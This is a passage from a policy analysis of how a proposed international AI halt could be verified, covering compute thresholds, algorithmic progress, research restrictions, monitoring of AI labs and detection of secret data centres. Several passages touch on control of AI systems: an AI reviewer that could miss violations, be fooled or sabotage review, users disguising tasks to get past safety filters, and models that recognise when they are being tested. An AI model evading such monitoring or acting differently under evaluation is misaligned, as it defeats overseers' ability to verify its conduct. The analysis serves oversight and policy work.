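Scher and colleagues raise the same objection to any scheme that controls only chips. They argue that if compute needs keep falling at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is the main reason the agreement restricts research as well as chips.

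### How fast compute needs fall

MIRI uses the historical rate, at which compute needs fall to a third each year. Researchers call this threefold yearly algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues take the rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models dating from 2012 to 2023.

A newer estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is the training computation in FLOP, b is the quality of the methods, and k is how much a model gains from extra computation. They estimated an average k of 0.168 by comparing large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of the same generation share methods. Among the most capable models, b rose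 by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k comes from only twelve models. The second Llama generation alone implies fourfold progress and the third implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores, they got about ninefold. The evidence doesn't rule out threefold progress, but that would be an optimistic assumption for a treaty to rely on.

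The same study suggests that better methods alone would raise the capability score by about 0.3 a year if training computation were held constant. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56, so models trained at a fixed cap would improve by that much roughly every two years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Both estimates assume that better methods save the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this assumption. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it does not hold for some of the biggest advances.

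Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much computation each version needed. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than half. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of language model, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. A 2024 study had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

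Much of the difference comes from gains that grow with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to 2023 computing budgets. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the progress they can explain to two advances, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

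Better methods help very small clusters less than the headline rates suggest, which is reassuring for inspectors worried about such clusters. It is less reassuring for runs near the Strict Threshold, where a violator could use most of the methods that help only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues measured the small gains on models with at most 29 million parameters, in runs millions of times smaller than 10^24 FLOP.

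### Anthropic's training figures

In December 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released unusually detailed information about its training. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

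backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. He pointed out that "most" models could exclude the largest ones. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third, so building its equal would still take 10^26. That is a hundred times the Strict Threshold, but Nesov is guessing, and the gap is smaller for the models that used considerably less.

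Kaplan's figures cover single training runs. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A secret project that had to rediscover Anthropic's methods would therefore need much more than 10^26 FLOP, though one that recruited engineers who already knew them could skip most of the experiments.

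### How long a fixed limit would last

Suppose again that a dangerous system would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. By Kaplan's figures, some of the best current models took no more than that, which makes the assumption more worrying. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in two years, so it could build the system once the requirement had fallen a hundredfold. A single H100 could do it in the same time after a 1,600-fold fall.

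The number of years it takes for a capability's compute needs to fall by a given factor is the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor. If compute needs fall threefold each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 / ln 3, or 4.2 years. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would by then need only 10^22, the level below which anyone may train without permission.

| Yearly progress | Source of the rate | Years for a hundredfold fall (16 H100s are enough) | Years for a 1,600-fold fall (one H100 is enough) |
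|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Threefold | Historical rate used by MIRI | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 1.5-fold (50%) | Rahman's assumption under the agreement | 11.4 | 18.2 |
| 1.12-fold (12%) | A tenth of the historical pace | 42 | 67 |

At either of the first two rates, chip controls alone would fail within a few years, while MIRI expects the halt might last decades. Even at 50% a year, the controls would probably fail before the halt ended. The agreement therefore depends on slowing research to roughly the rate in the last row, or on a dangerous system needing much more than 10^26 FLOP.

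The head of the Coalition Technical Body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the approval of both the United States and China. Inspectors would learn about progress partly from the approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A violator's secret discovery would not show up in those runs because they may use only approved techniques.

Lowering the training limit also means registering smaller clusters. If the Strict Threshold fell to 10^22 FLOP and the drafters still wanted an unregistered cluster to take two years to reach it, the registration limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to 0.16, roughly one high-end gaming card. Lowering both limits can work for a while, but it eventually leads to the monitoring of consumer computers that the drafters want to avoid.

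### Why a halt might slow progress

Most current research depends on large companies that a ban would force out of the field. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because few people would risk prison for it and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

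If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would slow progress from threefold to 12% a year, as in the last row of the table. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because competing companies now duplicate much of each other's work and a smaller field could concentrate on the most promising ideas. Rahman chose 50% a year after corresponding with the agreement's drafters, who aim to stop progress completely, but Rahman considers a partial reduction more realistic. On a logarithmic scale, 50% a year is a little over a third of the historical pace, which seems a reasonable guess for a ban that works imperfectly.

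A shortage of computing power would slow the remaining researchers too. Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, so a secret project without a big cluster would struggle to tell which of its ideas were good. But a cap on large training runs does little to stop innovations that can be developed on a few chips. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed fewer than eight H100s to develop.

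*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model in which better algorithms increase capability only up to a ceiling set by the available training computation. Once that computation stops growing, capability eventually stagnates, even if algorithms keep improving. The paper also offers a less reassuring explanation for the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were working with ever larger computers. Under a halt, the remaining researchers would have every reason to look for methods that work on small computers.

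Secrecy would also prevent discoveries from spreading. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders. In the model, they keep catching up as long as some progress reaches the whole field, but more slowly if the leaders keep their innovations to themselves. If a ban ended open publication, each secret project would have to rely mostly on its own discoveries, on theft, and on what everyone knew when the ban began.

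Plan A, the rival plan in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, takes the opposite approach to AI research: governments make all of it public while delaying superintelligence until 2040. Violators could then use every new method, so the plan depends even more heavily on finding every cluster large enough to matter. Another commenter on backslashN's post concluded from Kaplan's figures that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that the plan could sustain only a shorter pause.

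### Why progress might continue

The computation needed to train a model can fall suddenly, which average rates don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 computing budgets, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM, equal to four years of progress. If a secret project made a discovery with a 77-fold gain, the number of H100s it would need to build the 10^26 system in two years would fall from 1,600 to about 21. Inspectors might have no warning of such a discovery, whereas they would have at least some if progress were gradual.

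A more recent jump came from models trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when these models arrived. Kaplan's data show the same effect within one company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models did almost equally well in pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index. The agreement's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP would prohibit large reinforcement learning efforts, but not one so unexpectedly efficient that it stayed below the limit.

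A model can often do better without further training if it spends more computation on each answer, and Rahman notes that developers can use this as a substitute for a larger training run. The agreement permits this for existing models, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques, such as prompting, that don't change a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues see the growing role of computation during use as an early sign that limits on training may become less effective.

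AI might also move beyond deep learning, the approach behind all of today's leading systems. Scher and colleagues think a successful alternative would probably need far less computation, and they accept that the agreement would not survive one. Nobody can use past trends to estimate how likely this is, because they all describe deep learning. The agreement can only try to stop the research that would lead to such an alternative.

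### Comparing the proposed limits

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The next table compares their limit with the others, using the same assumptions about chip speed as before and MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. The laws in the table impose duties on developers of larger models without banning anything.

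| Limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s that reach it in two years | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's agreement | 16 | $500,000 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal; safety-testing rules in the EU AI Act | 160 | $5 million |
| 10^26 | Reporting rules in California's SB 53 | 1,600 | $50 million |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues' proposal; Aguirre's proposal | 16,000 | $500 million |

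Each tenfold reduction in the limit delays the date when a legal run can produce a given system. The delay is 2.1 years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, 1.3 years if it improves sixfold, and 5.7 years if it improves by 50%. Compared with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, MIRI's limit adds a little over six years of delay at the historical threefold rate and about 17 years at Rahman's 50% rate.

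The higher limits now look much too loose for a halt. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been legal under a limit of 10^26, and if Kaplan is right, a company could obey that limit and still lead the field. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the threshold in American AI laws to be lowered to 10^25. A limit of 10^27 would be easy to verify, because inspectors would only have to look for very large sites, but it would not stop much.

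A low training limit forbids many models weaker than those already in use and brings university laboratories and small companies under inspection. It does not directly make a secret run harder, since someone who needs 10^26 FLOP for a dangerous system has to hide the same 1,600 chips for two years whether the legal limit is 10^24 or 10^27. But it keeps legal training well below dangerous levels and, together with a low registration limit, makes even a modest undeclared cluster a violation in itself. The added restrictions seem justified to anyone who accepts MIRI's view of the risk, since the higher limits leave so little margin.

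Other measures would avoid the drift but have their own problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that pre-training loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better on this measure than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and inspectors can't measure the loss of a model they haven't found.

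In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. This would slow the search for better methods as well as the training runs. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by about a year, and recommend using that year to establish a lasting agreement, such as Plan A or MIRI's.

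### Does delay make verification harder?

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act soon because verification gets harder with time. The clearest example is that better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The drafters set the training limit at a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, their benchmark for August 2025. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that margin lasted one year. By December 2026, a run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, or 11 × 10^24 if the compute needed falls sixfold a year. To restore the original margin, the drafters would have to cut the limit to between about 0.9 × 10^23 and 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest cluster allowed without registration from 16 H100s to between one and four.

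Progress may also be accelerating. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. The estimate is a reason to doubt that the historical rate still holds, but it does not establish a new one.

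Delay also increases the number of chips that someone could hide and gives governments time to build secret sites. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet. Their most serious warning is that a limit on training would come too late if developers had already trained a system that is dangerous merely to run, or that can do AI research by itself. Inspectors would then have to control inference too, which would require much more intrusive checks on work that the agreement now permits.

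Some parts of verification would improve with time. A treaty signed in 2030 could start with better tools for checking registered data centres than one signed now. But governments can already solve that part of the problem by switching chips off. The tools would not help find small hidden clusters, which become more dangerous every year that research continues, because researchers find more efficient ways to train. Engineers would still know those methods after today's chips wore out.

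## Verifying restrictions on AI research

Lowering the thresholds every year would only postpone the failure of MIRI's chip controls, so the agreement would also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here partly because people learn from far less data than AI systems do, which suggests that researchers could still find much more efficient methods.

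The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. A Research Controls division would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, which means it may continue under monitoring. States would have to prevent banned research on their territory and could not fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

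Inspectors can count chips and cut off a data centre's power, but a new training method may be a few lines of code or something a researcher remembers. Aaron Scher argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint. How easily inspectors could detect forbidden research therefore depends heavily on how much hardware it needs.

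### How much hardware researchers need

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they grew out of. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

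These amounts are tiny by the agreement's standards. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations in total. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could repeat them in about 42 minutes. Scher concludes from Barnett's data that about two-thirds of the innovations needed less hardware than 16 H100s. If so, chip controls would have blocked only about a third of this research, even if every owner had obeyed them.

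A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they produce the same result as an older method more efficiently, and researchers can confirm that without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A limit on cluster size would cover such work, which uses too few operations to exceed a limit on the total.

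Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything companies kept secret, so developing these innovations took more compute than the figures show. But researchers with fewer chips could run their experiments for longer or design smaller ones.

The main argument for chip controls is that many ideas have to be tested at scale, which a secret project with 16 chips could not do. Barnett found that the computation used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none, while the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If both trends continued until 2028, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which is the Strict Threshold.

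That forecast is less reassuring than it seems. Computing power per dollar rose only 1.3-fold a year over the period, so researchers were spending more, perhaps simply because they could afford to. The trend describes what well-funded laboratories used, and a project that had to hide might manage with much less.

### The catalogue of mechanisms

Because chip controls alone would still allow a lot of research, Scher looked for other ways to check a ban. He lists 28 mechanisms, sorted by what they target and chosen with three kinds of violator in mind: a state with a secret project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups acting on their own.

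| Target | Number | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, international search warrants, lie detection, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review of research plans and publications, tests of models, checks on chip designers and factories |
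| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of what people use models for, detection of experiments, lists of approved models |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research from being built or copied, and securing algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 proposals are not verification in the usual sense. In one, world leaders would publicly declare that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. Others are weak. For example, companies could have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. This would be easy to arrange but, as Scher accepts, would not stop a highly competent violator.

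Governments could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements immediately, because these need no new technology. Resident auditors also have a precedent, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But Scher thinks automated methods would work best for organisations that have declared themselves, and those methods are further from ready.

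### Watching known organisations

After a halt, a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could still sell access to its existing models. Its engineers would still write code, much of it similar to the code they wrote to develop new models. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all of this code, along with experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so that foreign inspectors would not have to read the company's secrets.

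Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and some of those tools could be adapted to check code for banned research. It would be harder to prove to outsiders that the review had covered all the code. Inspectors would also have to trust the AI system not to miss violations, be fooled or sabotage the review. Because engineers can also write code on private laptops, Scher would add monitoring software to work devices and, if necessary, secure offices where phones are banned. These measures would make it harder for a company to break the rules on its own premises, but would do little to stop a few employees from doing banned research elsewhere.

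A second automated check would scan users' prompts and the models' answers and tool use for signs of AI research. Companies already scan for other forbidden uses, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates adding AI research to the list as a small difficulty. It rates proving to inspectors that the scanning is complete as a large one. Users could disguise a research task as something harmless, much as they now get around safety filters. The method also requires monitoring almost all the relevant chips, because running a model takes relatively few of them.

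The third check is a list of approved methods, which the agreement calls the AI Technique Whitelist. Inspectors compare a developer's code with the list before they approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Coalition Technical Body can approve a set of small changes in advance. It can also ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

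An approved list is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden methods. Inspectors only have to check whether a technique is on the list, not understand why it might be dangerous, and finding an unlisted technique is evidence that someone has been doing restricted research. Scher expects a violator with a small secret cluster to be tempted to develop methods there and then use the much larger registered clusters for the training run, where inspectors would notice the unlisted methods. This is probably the most useful idea in the catalogue, since it targets the stage at which a secret project most needs hardware.

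The list has two gaps. It doesn't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, and half of Barnett's innovations needed about a tenth of that or less, so most early experiments wouldn't be covered. MIRI could extend the list to smaller runs on registered chips, but that would require far more paperwork. The list also doesn't constrain training on hidden chips, where a violator can use any method.

Violations involving training data would be harder to detect. A developer could run an approved algorithm on much better data, perhaps written by a stronger model, and the code would still look legal. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but these need more work. Even with such proof, inspectors would have to decide whether the data broke the rules. Scher suggests simple limits, for instance on the share of AI-generated text, though he admits that improvements in data are hard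 to define.

Inspectors could also test models for abilities that the declared training doesn't explain. They could only test models they have access to, and a surprising score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation. Testing is also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) reports that public models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure. Some models also recognise when they are being tested.

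### How many people matter

Inspectors can monitor code and chips more easily if they know whose work to check. Scher and colleagues' estimates of the number of relevant experts differ by a factor of tens of thousands, depending on who counts as one.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
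| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The smallest figure is mostly opinion. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. The figure of 5,000 has a firmer basis, since six published lists of contributors to leading models total 2,708 names, and the drafters rounded up to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. In his later catalogue, Scher treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

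Governments could plausibly keep track of a few hundred researchers. They could check where the researchers work and interview them regularly, with an official from each researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. They could also pay them, since a halt would leave many AI researchers looking for jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, similarly found peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

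Scher's gut feeling is that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would slow to perhaps a third of its current rate. Measured on a logarithmic scale, threefold progress a year would fall to about 44% a year, close to the rate Rahman assumed. Compute needs would then take between 12 and 13 years to fall a hundredfold. Stopping the best 500 people would therefore provide a useful delay but would not sustain a halt for several decades, so inspectors would have to monitor many more researchers.

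Criminal penalties should discourage many of the others, though Scher's figure of 1% to 10% for the effort that would remain is only a guess. The figure is also of little use for judging a government project, whose staff would have their own state's protection. It doesn't cover a breakthrough outside deep learning either, which Scher and colleagues think might need only a few researchers.

### The missing definition and the cost to science

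These checks can't work properly until someone decides what they should detect. The draft bans improvements that would "significantly increase" a model's abilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs, and leaves the Research Controls division to interpret those words. Scher deliberately takes no position in his catalogue on what the ban should cover, and he has acknowledged that MIRI doesn't yet have a good, specific definition.

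The line between permitted and restricted research is hard to draw. The agreement permits and encourages research on particular applications, but the transformer came out of work on machine translation, and so did byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces that is also on Barnett's list. A reviewer in 2017 might well have approved both. Scher concedes that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult, which is a problem for any scheme that reviews plans in advance.

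A broad ban would be easier to verify than a narrow one. If all new training were illegal, inspectors would only have to tell training from inference, and methods for this already exist in some form. Under a narrow ban, they would have to tell forbidden experiments from permitted ones that put the same load on the chips. MIRI wants the restrictions to be as narrow as possible to spare legitimate science, but every exception gives violators another kind of permitted work to imitate. I don't see a way around this problem in the drafters' commentary, and it seems more basic than the immaturity of any particular tool.

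Verification would intrude on the privacy of ordinary people as well as researchers. To monitor how models are used, software would read what people type into chatbots on registered chips. Scientists in affected fields would have to submit papers before publication, although computer scientists are used to sharing code openly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. American law is also unsettled. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it.

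### When AI does the research

Watching a limited number of experts makes sense as long as human experts do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems didn't obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Scher gave a similar answer to the objection that states would cheat, saying that as far as he knew, AI wasn't yet driving progress, though it might soon.

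By the autumn of 2026, that had changed in at least one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

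The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem. Anthropic cooperated and gave outsiders unusual access for nearly three months, but they still couldn't determine how fast its research was moving or publish most of their best evidence.

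Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies that AI is multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Capability depends on training computation as well as methods, so if computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so this improvement requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates a multiplier of about ten, with great uncertainty, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

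Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers produced more ideas would buy more chips to test them. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computation to the power 0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast would take about five times as much labour if computation stayed fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if computation also rose 2.5-fold. Allowing for the added computation, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

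If Tadepalli is right, a secret project couldn't reproduce Anthropic's pace without a large stock of chips for experiments, and chip controls would restrain research more than Barnett's data suggest. If Cotra's figure is closer to correct, a small team with a good model could do roughly ten years' worth of thinking in one year, though it would still have to wait for its experiments. Either way, inspectors can no longer judge a project's strength by the number of experts who have disappeared from public view.

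Full automation of AI research would make secret projects even harder to detect. A secret project now needs both skilled people and chips, but Scher argues that it will need only chips once AI can do the research by itself. The operators can run as many copies of a model as their hardware allows, each with the same expertise. They don't have to recruit well-known scientists, whose absence foreign governments might notice, and there are far fewer people who could be questioned or become informers.

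The operators would still need the model, but Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state, and a government whose own companies had built the model might only have to keep a copy. He suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and rules for new training don't remove models that already exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

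Automating AI research would help inspectors in one way, because intensive monitoring of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Software could check everything an AI system writes on registered chips, but it could not monitor systems running on hidden chips.

METR's findings don't show that a hidden cluster could do this today. Anthropic's models work alongside skilled people, with far more computing power than a small secret site would have. The clearest gains are on tasks with definite answers. A secret site would also have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and testing their ideas. But the agreement lets people keep using existing models, and the more of the research those models can do, the less inspectors would learn from tracking a few hundred scientists.

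## Finding a secret government project

Unlike smugglers or companies that hide chips, a government that breaks the agreement does not have to fear the police, because it controls them. A state could sign, register nearly all its chips, and admit the inspectors, but keep some chips for a secret site. It could order the power company to keep quiet and imprison anyone who talks. Other countries would then depend on informers and on national technical means, their own ways of watching another state without its cooperation, such as satellites and intercepted signals.

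### What analysts can see from above

Civilian researchers at Epoch AI already watch the biggest data centres by satellite, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes similar work. But these researchers mostly study sites that somebody has already mentioned, and a competent secret project would try to stay small and go unmentioned. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch accepts that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumour or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of AI computing power.

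Without a tip, analysts have to recognise a data centre by its appearance, and the best clue is its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would normally use rows of tall cooling towers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd.

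Smaller sites are harder to identify by their cooling equipment because ordinary chillers are enough for them. A site with the computing power of 100 H100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The evidence that analysts can reliably spot the larger sites comes from a single test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built software that picks out data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every one below. The sample included only four smaller data centres, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Presumably, nobody had tried to disguise any of the buildings either. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that analysts might find smaller sites with more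 effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

False alarms are also a problem when the search covers a whole country. If software scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 buildings.

The 10-megawatt limit applies to electricity, so it allows more computing power with each generation of chips. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100 for about 1.4 times the electricity. A 10-megawatt site full of B200s would therefore have the computing power of roughly 16,000 H100s. A halt that tracked every new chip would stop this increase, but each year before the halt lets a government put more computing power into a building of the same size.

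Heat is another possible clue. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images taken from space, released one showing activity in the cooling systems and substations of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. Images like this could help confirm that a government had switched off a registered site. They are less useful for finding an unknown site, since bakeries and steelworks also give off heat all night.

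### Power records and other signals

A data centre uses about the same amount of electricity day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Investigators with access to a power company's records could look for that pattern, but many other sites share it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. The United States also has millions of customers that use about 100 kilowatts, the power used by 100 H100 chips.

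Power records help when combined with images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far too much electricity for its apparent purpose. But the power company has to cooperate, and it answers to the government that is cheating. That government could also generate its own electricity and leave no record.

Intercepting a secret site's data traffic would reveal little about its computing, because the huge flows of data in a training run stay on the site's internal network. Transfers in and out, such as software updates and copies of the finished model, are small and irregular, and the operators can carry them by hand. Spies could learn more by reading officials' messages or breaking into the computers of the firms that built the site.

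Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Vibration sensors are, however, one of the few ways to detect activity underground. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring AI computing without other countries' cooperation, which suggests that much of this capability does not exist yet.

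### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten's limits change when a government actively hides its site. They conclude that nobody could then rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They call these estimates very uncertain. Their conclusion is plausible because the main clue to a site of 10,000 is that its cooling towers are too large for its small building. A government could avoid that mismatch by putting the computers in a corner of a large factory that already has towers. Ten extra megawatts would also be hard to notice at an aluminium smelter that uses several hundred.

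Some analysts have worried about data centres on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and found that power and cooling would be manageable. Repairs would be the main obstacle, since large training runs need technicians to reseat cables and clean optical connectors by hand. A state could install enough spare equipment to do without these repairs, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

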